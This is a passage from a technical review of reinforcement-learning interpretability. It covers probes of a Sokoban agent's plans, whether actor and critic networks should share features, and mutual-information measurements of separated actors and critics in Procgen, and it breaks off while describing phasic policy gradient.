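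Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict what the agent would do later in the level. One predicted which way a box would next move off each square. Others predicted which way the agent would leave each square, which box it would move next and which target it would fill next.

They then tested whether the network used this information. If h stands for the activations that a probe reads and p for the probe's weights, the intervention was

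h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) max(0, α − p·h)

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's output to a chosen level α. For the direction probes, they also set the outputs for the competing directions to zero. The test was whether the agent then acted accordingly:

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, maximum 100) | Interventions that changed the action as intended | Same, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
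| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure counts an intervention as successful if it worked for at least one alternative direction or choice. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced it because the agent often resisted pushes that would have left a box stuck.

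The box-direction and next-box probes both predicted well, but interventions with the box-direction probe changed the agent's behaviour about nine times as often as those with the next-box probe. The shared trunk contained both kinds of information, but the policy used the box directions much more. These directions amount to a plan, and the interventions are good evidence that the policy follows it.

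Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion with an agent of the same type. They designed levels with a short and a long route, and added the probes' directions to the network's activations to make the agent take the long one. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases when the agent walked the route, and in 56.2% to 80.6% when it pushed a box along the route. Interventions with random probes succeeded in at most about a third of cases on average.

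The agent's own direction had much more effect in these levels than in the first experiment. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a likely reason. Features for the agent's direction affect its moves only when it is not pushing a box, and the levels with two walking routes tested that situation.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that they could read the plan without probes. Of the 96 channels in the network's memory, 59, which they called path channels, directly recorded where the agent or a box would go. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The difference is not mainly due to the number of channels, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%. Directly changing the box-movement channels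 redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases.

In their 2024 work, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained probes to predict the value head's output from the memory layers. Probes that used the whole board accounted for 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the value, depending on the layer, while probes that used only one square at a time accounted for 41.0% to 79.2%. Averaging each channel over the board removes all information about where things are, but probes that used these averages still accounted for 95.2% to 99.5%.

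An average over the board can show how many squares are on the agent's route, but not which route the agent will take. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore thought the successful probes were probably indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on. The later work on path channels similarly suggests that the value head counts the active squares in those channels.

This count nearly determines the value because of how the game is scored. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for placing a box and gains 10 for finishing the level. The discount factor is 0.97, low enough that distance matters a great deal. With one box left, the value is about 7.5 when there are 10 steps to go and about 2.6 when there are 30.

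If the value head does count the squares in the plan, the critic and the policy depend on the same features. This would be a better match than in the CoinRun experiments and would support the claim that the policy uses the features behind the value. However, the evidence that the value head counts squares comes from how well the probes fit. Confirming it would require switching off part of the plan in the path channels and checking that the value changes by the expected amount.

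Even then, the value would reveal very little of the plan. Two plans that push different boxes to different targets have nearly the same value if they take equally long and the boxes reach their targets at about the same times. We could estimate from the value alone how many steps the agent will take, but we couldn't tell which way it will go. To find that out, we would have to look at the features the value head uses to compute the value.

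Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that the agent compares possible plans and picks the one with the highest value. They checked whether the single-square probes were picking up the values of different plans, and saw no such pattern.

The later analysis of the network's weights points to another mechanism. The network extends paths outwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. Where two paths compete, the more strongly activated one suppresses the other. The network usually settles on the shorter path because it connects first. Activation strength doesn't reflect path length, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

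The agent therefore usually chooses short plans, and its critic gives them higher values, but those values do not appear to cause the choice. In ordinary levels, assuming that the agent pursues high value would correctly predict many of its choices, but the assumption would fail when a longer path happened to connect first.

*Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports a comparable gap in language-model agents, which have no value head. The researchers estimated the value of each action by sampling 40 continuations under the model's own policy. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from the model's activations which of two actions had the higher value, and compared the classifier's ranking with the model's preferences. The activations contained information about which action was better, but this information did not determine what the model did.

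## Why would a critic need different features from the policy, and what happens when the two are split?

In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so the critic can use the plan the policy follows to estimate how long a level will take. Many other games show only part of a level at a time, so an agent can often see which way to go but not how far, and the critic's prediction depends on the distance. Raileanu and Fergus argued that this pushes the critic towards features the policy doesn't need, and that these features make the policy worse on new levels when the two share a trunk.

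### Two Ninja levels

Their example comes from Ninja, a Procgen game in which the goal is always to the right and reaching it earns 10 points. Two levels open with the same arrangement of character, bombs and platform, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. Moving right is correct in both. A standard PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50, so with γ = 0.999 the opening frames have different values:

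10 × 0.999²⁴ ≈ 9.76 and 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 9.51

A critic that used only the positions of the character, bombs and platform would have to give both frames the same value. If the two levels came up equally often, its best prediction would be 9.64, which is off by about 0.13 each time. To do better, the critic would need a feature that distinguishes the levels, such as the background colour. A PPO agent trained on 200 levels did predict a higher value for the black level. But the black background doesn't make the level short, and a new level with a black background could just as well be long.

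An error of 0.13 is small relative to a reward of 10, but each extra step to the goal lowers the value by about 0.01, so the error is as large as the reduction from a 13-step delay. The gap between levels is much wider when the agent sometimes fails. If it died half the time in the blue level, the value of that opening frame would be about 4.8.

The argument is still in use. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) gives it as the reason for training separate policy and value networks.

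### Value error and new levels

If the argument is right, a shared-trunk agent with a very accurate critic should do badly on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus tested this by training PPO agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels of each Procgen game. In most games, the agents trained on more levels ended with a higher value error and scored better on new levels. In a single environment, by contrast, a more accurate critic tends to go with a better agent.

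They also looked at the values that agents predicted for the opening frames of 200 levels in Climber, Jumper and Ninja, where an opening frame reveals little about the rest of the level. Every agent's training set included these 200 levels. Agents trained on more levels generally predicted more similar values across the 200, so the critics with small training sets had probably memorised individual levels.

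That is good evidence about the critic but weak evidence that the critic harmed the policy, because the number of training levels affects both measurements. A critic can memorise 200 levels more easily than 10,000, and training on 10,000 levels exposes the policy to more of the situations that come up in new ones. We would expect the same correlation even if the actor and critic shared nothing.

A better test keeps the levels fixed and changes only the critic's information. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) did this by giving the critic, but not the actor, a number identifying the current level. The agents trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels of each Procgen game. The most successful version, which gave the critic a separate value head for each level, raised the average score on unseen levels by 40.8%. So giving the critic the level's exact identity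 can help generalisation rather than hurt it.

The size of the gain may depend on the baseline being weak. On new CoinRun levels, the score rose from 5.76 to 6.80, but Raileanu and Fergus's ordinary PPO agent scored 8.6 after the same number of steps on the same number of levels.

Liu and colleagues also tried giving the number to the actor. They used BipedalWalker, in which a simulated two-legged robot crosses uneven ground, and agents whose actor and critic had separate trunks. When only the critic received the number, which identified the current terrain among the 100 used in training, the return on new terrains rose from 90.7 to 190.4 in the better of two versions. When the actor received it too, the return collapsed on both the training terrains and the new ones. Overfitting can't fully explain the collapse, because memorising the training terrains would have kept the return on them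 high.

### Why the critic's accuracy matters to the actor

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a small example. An easy and a hard environment come up equally often and share one state, which looks the same in both. There the agent chooses between two actions:

| | Return in the easy environment | Return in the hard environment |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Action 2 | 0.9 | 0 |

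Action 1 earns more than action 2 in both environments. It earns 1 in the easy environment, where action 2 earns 0.9, and 0.2 in the hard one, where action 2 earns less. Once the policy mostly chooses action 1, a critic whose features don't distinguish the environments predicts about 0.6, the average of 1 and 0.2. In the easy environment, action 2 then gets an advantage of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, so training makes the worse action more likely. In the hard environment, action 1 gets 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so training makes the better action less likely. A critic whose features distinguish the environments avoids both errors because it predicts about 1 in the easy one and 0.2 in the hard one.

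These mistakes cancel on average because the critic's prediction is the same for every action in the state. Liu and colleagues proved that in simple models of this kind, the policy converges to the best action with either critic. But an agent learns from a limited number of individual samples, and with the uninformed critic, some of its updates keep moving the policy in the wrong direction.

In a long game, how much the critic's error affects the actor depends on how that error changes from frame to frame. GAE compares successive predictions, so a constant error mostly cancels out. With the usual Procgen settings, only about 2% of it reaches the advantage estimate when the end of the episode is far away. An error that changes during the episode, or is still there when it ends, has a larger effect. In the Ninja example, a constant error of 0.13 throughout the opening would therefore have little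 effect on the actor.

### The assembly line

The Ninja example shows that a critic can need extra features. Garcin and colleagues described a more extreme case, a task in which features that give the critic exactly what it needs are useless to the policy.

An agent inspects parts on an assembly line. It sees the specifications for the current level, the parts on the line and the part being inspected, and accepts or rejects that part. A correct decision earns more reward than a mistake. The episode ends when the agent accepts a defective part or the line is empty. Levels differ in their specifications and in the number and order of the parts.

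Garcin and colleagues call a representation optimal if a head reading it can reach the lowest loss that any representation would allow, and if it has the fewest distinct states of all the representations that make this possible.

Suppose a correct decision earns 1, a mistake earns 0 and there is no discounting. An agent that always decides correctly then has a value equal to the number of parts left:

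| Parts left | Current part | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | good | accept | 2 |
| 2 | defective | reject | 2 |
| 1 | good | accept | 1 |
| 1 | defective | reject | 1 |

The actor's optimal representation has two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject", however long the line is. The critic's has one state for each possible value, so it is effectively a count of the remaining parts. That count doesn't show whether the current part is defective, so a policy head given only this count can't act optimally. Garcin and colleagues say the best such a policy could do is reject everything, which avoids ending the episode early, though accepting everything would earn more reward if defects were rare enough.

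This is the worst case for someone using the critic to understand the policy. The policy depends entirely on whether the part is defective, but a probe of the critic's optimal representation would not recover that information.

The result changes if the agent makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts one defective part in ten. With one part left, the value is 1 if the part is good and 0.9 if it is defective, so an accurate critic needs the defect feature. This may partly explain why the critic of the 2020 CoinRun agent was so useful for finding buzzsaws, which still sometimes killed the agent. A critic may reveal less about a hazard as the policy gets better at handling it.

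### Where the argument fails

The claim that a critic must recognise levels assumes that it sees only part of each level. If the whole Ninja level were visible, the critic could estimate the remaining steps from the distance to the goal, a feature that would carry over to new levels. The policy might still not need that distance, but the critic would gain less from memorising backgrounds. Raileanu and Fergus expect their method to help most in partially observed games that have a goal to reach and levels of varying length.

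A large training set also weakens the argument. In one Ninja level, the value predicted by a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly as the agent advanced, much as it did for the CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels. The predictions of an agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend.

The assembly-line result depends on the second condition, maximal compression. With three parts on the line, a shared trunk needs six states to distinguish every combination of action and value. That is more than either head needs, but both heads could then produce perfect outputs. PPO's loss doesn't directly reward using the fewest states, and a trunk that outputs 256 numbers can easily represent six. If the trunk is too small for both heads, the policy may lose information it needs. Otherwise, the critic's features harm the policy only if learning them interferes with learning the policy's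 features, or if the policy head comes to depend on them.

Splitting the networks does not by itself stop the actor from memorising levels, because the actor's loss rewards any feature that leads to good actions in training. In an example from Garcin and colleagues, an agent learns that three objects on the line mean it is in level 1, where it should reject the triangle. The agent could learn this rule without any influence from a critic.

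### Two conflicting results

The simplest remedy is to give the actor and the critic separate networks, with only the advantage estimates passed between them. The two main experiments on Procgen gave conflicting results on whether this works.

Cobbe and colleagues compared shared and separate networks for PPO in an appendix to their work on phasic policy gradient, and concluded that sharing was critical in Procgen. Raileanu and Fergus describe the separate networks' training performance as drastically worse, with no sign of progress in many games. They attribute this to the policy's gradients, which are too sparse and noisy to learn visual features from easily, while the value error gives the shared trunk a training signal at every step.

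Garcin and colleagues found the opposite. Their separate-network PPO agents scored higher than shared ones on both training levels and new levels. Separate networks have about twice as many parameters, so they also compared models of different sizes. The separate version still did better than a shared model with four times as many parameters, which makes extra capacity an unlikely explanation. (They cite Cobbe and colleagues as having found a benefit from full separation too, but that benefit came from phasic policy gradient, not from plain separation.)

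Many settings were the same in both experiments, including the learning rate, the discount factor and λ. These were the main differences:

| | Cobbe and colleagues | Garcin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Total steps | 100 million | 25 million |
| Steps collected per round | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| Number of rounds | about 1,526 | about 1,526 |
| Passes over the data, shared network | 3 | 3 |
| Passes over the data, separate networks | not stated | 1 for the actor, 9 for the critic |
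| Effect of separating | far worse | better |

The number of passes is the obvious possible explanation, because separate networks let the designer train the critic for many more passes than the actor. When Cobbe and colleagues varied the passes independently in phasic policy gradient, one pass was almost always enough for the policy, while extra training of the value function generally helped. Garcin and colleagues used the numbers of passes that Raileanu and Fergus had found best for their own separate-network agent, after trying one, three or six for the actor and one, five or nine for the critic.

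The extra training passes could therefore explain much of the improvement that Garcin and colleagues measured. Their separate critic got three times as many passes as the shared one, and the comparison of model sizes doesn't correct for this. The extra training is a real benefit of separation, but a different one from specialised features.

The failure in the earlier experiment is harder to explain this way. If Cobbe and colleagues gave both separate networks three passes, the critic had as much training as in the shared agent, with no interference from the policy. The separate agent's policy trunk received no value gradient, but neither did the actors that Garcin and colleagues trained, and those learned well from the same kind of images, with a third as many passes and a quarter as much data per round. Either three passes harm an actor that has no value gradient, or something else differed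 between the experiments, such as the implementation or the choice of levels.

The difference in passes probably explains only part of the conflict. To settle the matter, someone would have to train separate networks with three passes each, and then with one and nine, using the same code and levels. Until then, the claim that an actor can't learn from Procgen images without value gradients is too strong. Later papers often repeat it, but Raileanu and Fergus cite Cobbe and colleagues' experiment as support and did not run their own.

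Simply separating the actor and critic networks can therefore work, even though no value loss trains the policy's trunk. In these agents, probing the critic can't even show that a feature is present in the policy's network.

### Splitting the network partway

The actor and critic can also share their early layers and have separate later ones. *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Nafi, Ali and Hsu, 2024) compared four designs based on the IMPALA image network on the easy setting of all 16 Procgen games, with five runs per game.

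| Design | Convolutional layers shared | Convolutional layers in total | Hours on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 15 | 15 | 3–4 |
| Late separation | 10 | 20 | 3–5 |
| Early separation | 5 | 25 | 3–5 |
| Full separation | 0 | 30 | 5–10 |

On new levels, late separation had the best median and the best interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the runs), while full separation had a slightly higher ordinary mean. Early separation did worse than late separation on all these measures, even though it gives the policy and the critic more separate layers. If conflicting features were the only problem, more separation should have helped.

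Nafi and colleagues suggest that the actor's private layers suffer from the lack of value gradients, and that early separation gives the actor more of these layers. Under late separation, the value error still trains the ten layers that detect edges and parts of objects, which both the actor and the critic can use, and the last five layers can specialise. This fits Raileanu and Fergus's explanation of why plain separation failed.

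A follow-up experiment suggests that the training schedule also matters. In four games, Nafi and colleagues trained the early-separation design with separate phases for the policy and the value, each with its own number of passes. This helped in most cases but not all. They also added an advantage head to the policy's part of the network, which helped in some games, including Dodgeball and StarPilot.

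The policy network in their fully separate design also had an advantage head, as in the DAAC agent of Raileanu and Fergus, so the design doesn't test separation alone. Its good results therefore don't contradict those of Cobbe and colleagues.

Late separation did well except in Plunder, a game about firing cannonballs at enemy ships, where only full separation did well. A bar on the screen counts down the time left in the episode, so it is very informative about value, but the policy has to aim at the right ships. Nafi and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that most affected each network at two moments of play. The policy responded mainly to the whole bar with late separation, but to the end of the bar and the enemy ships with full separation.

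This differs from the Ninja problem because the bar means the same thing in every level. A feature can carry over perfectly to new levels and still distract the policy. But the heat maps cover only two moments, and a value gradient in the policy network can't by itself ruin performance on new levels. In Raileanu and Fergus's experiments, phasic policy gradient scored 14.3 on new Plunder levels and shared PPO 5.2, although both train the policy's trunk to predict value.

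In a partly separated agent, how much a probe of the critic shows about the policy depends on the layer probed. The policy and critic both use the tenth convolutional layer, so a feature found there is also available to the policy, but a feature found only in the critic's last block may be missing from the policy's last block.

### When the input is not an image

In simulated robot control, the network usually receives a short list of measurements, such as joint angles and speeds. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* compared shared and separate networks on five such tasks. For each task, the researchers trained agents with 4,000 random combinations of architectural settings and compared the 95th percentile of performance for shared and separate networks, which is roughly the best result a designer could expect from trying 20 combinations. Separate networks did better on four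 of the five tasks.

The best sizes for the two networks also differed. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the best results came from a policy network with 16 to 32 units per layer and a value network with 256. A policy network that was too large or too small could hurt performance considerably, while a wide value network had no apparent drawback. The researchers recommended a wide value network that shares no layers with the policy.

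Cobbe and colleagues suspected that sharing matters more in Procgen because the input is an image. An agent that receives joint angles doesn't first have to learn to detect objects, so its actor has less to gain from the critic's gradients. The results on robot control fit this view, but memorising levels can't explain them, since the agents were trained and tested on the same task. Separation must have helped there for some other reason, such as less interference or being able to choose each network's size separately.

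## What has been measured inside separated actors and critics?

Scores can show whether separating the actor and critic helped, but not which features each network learned. To measure those features, Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents with shared and with separate trunks on all 16 Procgen games, then estimated how much information each trunk's output held about the level, the value and how the game changes from step to step. The differences between the separate trunks were mostly those the assembly-line example predicts. Surprisingly, the separate actor held more information about value than the shared trunk did, although it was not trained with a value loss.

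### Measuring the information in features

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of x and y. If the two quantities are unrelated, p(x, y) equals p(x)p(y) and every logarithm is zero. Suppose a game has two equally common levels. A feature that always matches the level has ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information about it (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). A feature that matches the level 90% of the time has 0.37 nats, and one that matches it half the time has none.

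Nobody knows these probabilities for a trunk that outputs 256 numbers, so Garcin and colleagues used an estimator that works with nearest neighbours. To estimate information about the level, it takes each sampled frame and finds the third-nearest frame from the same level, where distance is the distance between the two frames' features. It then counts the frames from any level that lie within that distance. If there are N frames in total, n of them from this level and m within the distance, the frame contributes roughly

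ln [ (3 / n) / (m / N) ]

and the estimate is the average of these contributions. Garcin and colleagues sampled 4,096 timesteps. With 200 equally common levels, about 20 of the frames come from each. If the features separate the levels perfectly, only the three frames from the same level lie within the distance, and the contribution is about 5.3 nats, the maximum. If the features have nothing to do with the level, about 600 frames lie within the distance and the contribution is about zero. For a continuous quantity such as value, the estimator looks for frames with similar values instead of frames from the same level. Using other numbers of neighbours or other measures of distance gave broadly the same results.

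Garcin and colleagues took samples from agents playing their training levels at the end of training. They left out every odd-numbered timestep, so that no frame could count both as a current frame and as the next one. They also left out unfinished episodes, because they measured value as the discounted reward the agent went on to collect. Their estimates of value information therefore don't depend on whether the critic's predictions were right.

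### The four measures

In the formulas below, Z stands for the features of one frame and Z′ for the features of the next. L is the level, V is the discounted future reward, and A is the action taken between the two frames. The percentages are changes relative to a PPO agent with a shared trunk.

| Information in the features about | Formula | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level | I(Z; L) | −20% | +35% |
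| Value | I(Z; V) | +37% | +41% |
| The action between two frames | I((Z, Z′); A) | +23% | −48% |
| Which frames follow each other | I(Z; Z′) | −96% | +324% |

The separate critic held about 1.7 times as much information about the level as the separate actor. This fits the argument from the Ninja levels that a critic gains more than a policy from recognising the level. Garcin and colleagues also proved that the actor's level information limits its generalisation gap, the difference between its average return on the training levels and on all levels:

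gap ≤ √( 2D² · I(Z_A; L) / |L| )

Here Z_A stands for the actor's features, |L| is the number of training levels, and no value exceeds D/2 in magnitude. Because of the square root, a 20% reduction in level information lowers this limit by only about 11%. The real gap may also be far below the limit, so we can't use the formula to predict how much better the separate actor will do on new levels.

The separate actor's features held about 2.4 times as much information about the action as the critic's. The actor's figure is high partly because the policy head computes the action probabilities from the actor's features alone, so those features must keep whatever in the frame influenced the action. The same is true of a shared trunk. The critic had lost almost half of this information. Its figure is more informative than the actor's, because a separate critic doesn't have to keep information about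 the action.

Information about which frames follow each other changed the most. The critic had more of this information than the actor, as we would expect from the assembly line, where a count of the remaining parts predicts the next count but "accept" or "reject" doesn't predict the next decision.

The sizes of those two changes are less trustworthy. In Garcin and colleagues' plots, this measure runs only from 0 to about 0.6, so the shared trunk's figure can be at most about 0.15 and the separate actor's less than 0.01. That is implausibly low. Consecutive frames look almost alike and the level stays the same throughout an episode, so features that hold information about the level should also hold some about the next frame's features. The estimator probably misses much of the information when both quantities consist of hundreds of numbers.

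Garcin and colleagues proved that if a trunk keeps all the available information on both the action measure and the succession measure, its next features depend only on its current features and the action. Neither separate trunk came close to meeting this condition, since each gained on one measure and lost on the other. The sum of the two measures did not correlate significantly with performance, so an agent can evidently play well with features that would make a poor model of the game.

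Like the comparison of scores, the comparison with the shared trunk is weakened by the separate critic's extra passes over the data, which could by themselves have raised its level information. However, Garcin and colleagues report that in four robot-control tasks with a video playing in the background, actors and critics also specialised, although each made only one pass. The number of passes is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

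### Value information without a value loss

On three of the measures, the shared trunk falls between the separate actor and critic, as we would expect if sharing forces a compromise. The exception is value, where both separate trunks held more information than the shared one, and the critic held only about 3% more than the actor.

In separate-network PPO, the critic can influence the actor only through the advantage estimates. Garcin and colleagues considered two ways in which these could have raised the actor's value information:

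- **Data collection:** the advantages change the policy, and the new policy visits situations whose frames contain more information about value. The actor's features then contain more of it too, even if the trunk has become no better at extracting it.
- **Knowledge transfer:** training on the advantages teaches the actor's trunk to extract the same information as the critic's trunk.

The data-collection explanation is possible because value depends on how the agent plays, even when the rules of the game have not changed. Suppose there is a buzzsaw in half of the frames, and two agents each fail half the time. The first fails at random, so its frames contain no information about whether it will succeed. The second fails exactly when there is a buzzsaw, so each of its frames contains 0.69 nats of information about whether it will succeed. The two agents score the same, but a network with a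 buzzsaw feature would hold value information only in the second agent.

To tell the explanations apart, Garcin and colleagues calculated what they call compression efficiency, the share of the information in the frames that reaches the features:

C(Z; V) = min( I(Z; V) / I(O; V), 1 )

Here O is the frame itself. They calculated the share for level information in the same way:

| Share of available information in the features | Shared trunk | Separate actor | Separate critic |
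|---|---|---|---|
| About the level | 65.2% | 52.3% | 88.4% |
| About value | 89.3% | 90.1% | 93.7% |

The policy doesn't choose which level it plays, and the level information in the frames hardly varied. The share of it that the actor extracted fell by a fifth, as did the actor's total level information, so a separate actor does extract less of it. The actor's total value information rose by 37% while the share it extracted barely changed, so the extra information must have already been in the frames, which did contain more value information when the networks were separate. Garcin and colleagues therefore favour the data-collection explanation, and say that their results appear to rule out knowledge transfer, at least in PPO.

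The cap in the formula weakens this test. Features computed from a frame can't contain more information about value than the frame does, so the true ratio never exceeds 1. The estimated ratio can exceed 1, because the estimator sometimes underestimates the information in an image of 12,288 numbers. Garcin and colleagues count such results as 100%. If many of the ratios behind the averages were at the cap, the actor's trunk could have become better at extracting value without any visible change in the averages.

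The action measure suggests that the cap matters. Both networks used the same frames, so the actor's share of the action information should also be about 2.4 times the critic's. The reported shares are 99.9% for the actor and 85.6% for the critic. Most of the expected difference is missing, probably because the actor's ratios were at the cap. The nearly equal figures of 89.3% and 90.1% are therefore compatible with some knowledge transfer.

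The frames might also have contained more value information simply because the separate agents played better, since a more competent agent may have more predictable returns. To rule this out, someone would have to change the critic without improving the agent.

### Changing only the critic

Garcin and colleagues made such a change by adding a training objective to the separate critic and leaving the actor's objective unchanged. One objective, MICo, arranges a trunk's features so that the distance between two states reflects the difference in their values. Another, dynamics prediction, trains the features to capture how the game responds to actions.

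Each objective changed the critic's features roughly as intended. MICo tended to increase the information they held about value, the level and which frames follow each other, and to reduce the information they held about the action. Dynamics prediction tended to do the reverse. More surprisingly, the actor's features often changed in similar but smaller ways, although the actor shared no weights with the critic.

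The frames also changed. In most cases, MICo on the critic made the frames more informative about value and about which frames follow each other, while dynamics prediction made pairs of frames more informative about the action. An objective applied only to the critic therefore changed which situations the agents visited. This is the best evidence for the data-collection explanation. The change is hard to attribute to better play, since MICo on the critic generally made the agents worse.

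The shares of available information are less clear-cut:

| Objective added to the critic | Critic, level | Critic, action | Actor, value | Actor, level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 85.6% | 90.1% | 52.3% |
| MICo | 90.3% | 82.7% | 93.9% | 60.4% |
| Dynamics prediction | 77.4% | 99.1% | 86.8% | 52.8% |

Neither objective significantly changed the share of value information that the actor extracted, which is what the data-collection explanation predicts. But with MICo on the critic, the share of level information that the actor extracted rose from 52.3% to 60.4%, an increase that Garcin and colleagues mark as statistically significant. The amount of level information in the frames had not changed significantly, so richer data can't explain the increase, and the actor's trunk had become better at extracting the information.

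The rise could reflect knowledge transfer from critic to actor. If the critic recognises the level, its advantage estimates may also depend on the level, and the actor may then learn to tell levels apart. Alternatively, the new policy may have visited situations in which recognising the level helped it choose actions. The evidence is too weak to decide between these explanations, because the difference is just under twice its standard error and is one of dozens of comparisons. Still, it makes "the critic affects only the data" too strong a conclusion.

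The critic's influence on data collection also doesn't necessarily help the agent. With MICo, the critic's share of the available value information rose from 93.7% to 100%, yet scores generally fell. Garcin and colleagues think such an objective can bias the policy's updates so much that the policy fails to reach the best behaviour. They also found that adding an advantage head to the actor made no noticeable difference alone but produced a sharp gain when the critic was trained with MICo. The value information in the frames fell at the same time, so the advantage head may have cancelled some of the critic's influence.

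### Newer evidence on the critic's influence

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites these measurements as evidence that the actor and critic specialise. Other recent experiments are relevant to parts of the explanation, but they use different methods and do not repeat the measurements.

The data-collection explanation requires the critic to change how the agent behaves. Liu and colleagues use simple models to show that it can do so even when it leaves the average update unchanged, because each update changes the policy that collects the next sample. When the critic can tell the environments apart, training reaches a point after which every update makes the best action more likely, which never happens with an uninformed critic. Agents with different critics can therefore have quite different policies even if they stop training at the same moment.

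Liu and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots show this influence between networks that share no parameters. They varied the robot's body weight, left it out of the observation, and gave only the critic a number identifying which of ten weights was in use. On HalfCheetah, the average return was about 2,600 with this number and 2,050 without it. When the critic lacked the number, the advantages were systematically too high for light bodies and too low for heavy ones. The actors had the same design and never received the number, so the improvement must have come through the advantages. Liu and colleagues did not measure the features, so their results don't show that a critic leads the agent towards frames that are informative about value.

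Training one actor on data collected by another is a more direct way to isolate the effect of the data. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro, 2025) did this with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience and trains the actor to choose actions that get high values from the critic. The actor and the critics had separate networks, and the smallest actor had 1% of the normal number of weights. Small actors performed worse than full-sized ones. A full-sized actor also performed worse when it learned from data that small actors had collected, while the smallest actor generally improved with data from a full-sized one. Much of the problem was therefore the data, not only the small network's limited capacity.

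The critic contributed to this problem. Soft actor-critic normally uses the lower of two critics' estimates, and agents with small actors had particularly low estimates. Using the average or the higher estimate instead often recovered much of the lost performance. It also improved several measurements of the critics' features, including their rank, but had no notable effect on the same measurements in the actor. So changing how the critics' estimates are used can improve behaviour without obviously changing the actor's features. However, the effects were weaker with image inputs, and the actor in this algorithm depends on the critic's output more directly than a PPO actor does.

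*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) also provides new evidence that the two training objectives favour different features. The paper compares a shared-trunk PPO agent with a DQN agent, which has no actor and learns only the values of actions. Both agents had the same image network and were trained to solve a maze. The researchers compared the features of every pair of positions in the maze. In the PPO agent, positions with the same best action had similar features. In the DQN agent, the similar pairs were positions that play equivalent parts in the maze, such as mirror images of each other, which in this maze also have the same value.

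The data might have caused the difference, since a PPO agent learns from its latest play and a DQN agent from stored experience. To check, Halvagal and colleagues trained another agent that learns only values but, like PPO, uses its latest play. Its features resembled the DQN agent's, which is good evidence that the training objective caused the difference. This suggests that the policy's objective can dominate a shared trunk, though the experiment doesn't include a separate critic. The PPO critic's values were also less accurate than the DQN agent's.

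### What this means for reading a separate critic

Features in a separate critic's trunk are a biased guide to those in the actor's. A probe of the critic is likely to find more information about the level and the episode's progress than the actor holds, and to miss features that distinguish one action from another. This bias is hard to correct for because it is only partial. The actor still had 52% of the available level information, so if a probe finds the background colour in the critic, the actor's network may or may not contain it.

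Value is easier to study because researchers can look for it in the actor without using the critic. The separate actor held about 90% of the value information available in the frames, so they could train a probe to predict the return from the actor's features. The probe might recover less than 90%, because mutual information includes every statistical relationship, even those too complicated for a simple probe to detect.

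A probe of this kind could succeed even if the actor neither computes value nor uses it to choose actions. Some features, such as one that detects buzzsaws, help with both predicting value and choosing actions, so value information can be a by-product of features that the policy needs for other reasons. Garcin and colleagues did not test how removing features affects the action probabilities, so we don't know how much of the additional value information the policy used, if any.

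The probe might also fail on new levels. Value information can come from features that mean the same thing everywhere, such as the distance to the coin, or from recognising a level in which the agent usually does well. Garcin and colleagues give a formula that divides the total into these two parts:

I(Z; V) = I(Z; V | L) + [ I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | V) ]

I(Z; V | L) is the information the features give about value once the level is known, and the bracketed term is the level-specific part. The paper's four measures give only their sum. The separate actor had more value information and less level information than the shared trunk, which suggests that it did not gain value information simply by memorising levels. But in the paper's plots, the actor's level information is several times larger than its value information, so it could still account for all of the value information.

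## What does phasic policy gradient copy from the critic into the policy?

Garcin and colleagues found value information in separate actors that had not been trained with a value loss. Phasic policy gradient (PPG), the intermediate design from Cobbe and colleagues, deliberately adds such information to the actor by periodically training its separate network to predict value.

The algorithm passes only a set of numbers to the policy network, whose trunk can learn to predict them from features that differ from the critic's. Cobbe and colleagues describe this as distilling features from the value function into the policy network. If the features themselves were copied, studying the critic would be a good way to find out what the policy network contains.

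### The two phases

PPG is meant to let the value error help train the policy's features, which is the main benefit of a shared trunk. It alternates between two phases, so it doesn't have to weight the value error against the policy's objective or train the policy and the critic for the same number of passes over the data.

The policy phase repeats the following steps 32 times:

1. The agent plays with its current policy. The recorded steps are called a rollout.
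2. The algorithm uses GAE to compute an advantage estimate Âₜ and a value target V̂ₜ for each step.
3. The actor's network makes one pass over the rollout, maximising PPO's clipped objective L plus an entropy bonus.
4. The critic's network makes one pass over the same rollout, minimising its own loss.
5. The algorithm stores the states and their value targets in a buffer.

The critic's loss is half the squared error of its prediction, V_C:

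L_value = E[ ½ (V_C(sₜ) − V̂ₜ)² ]

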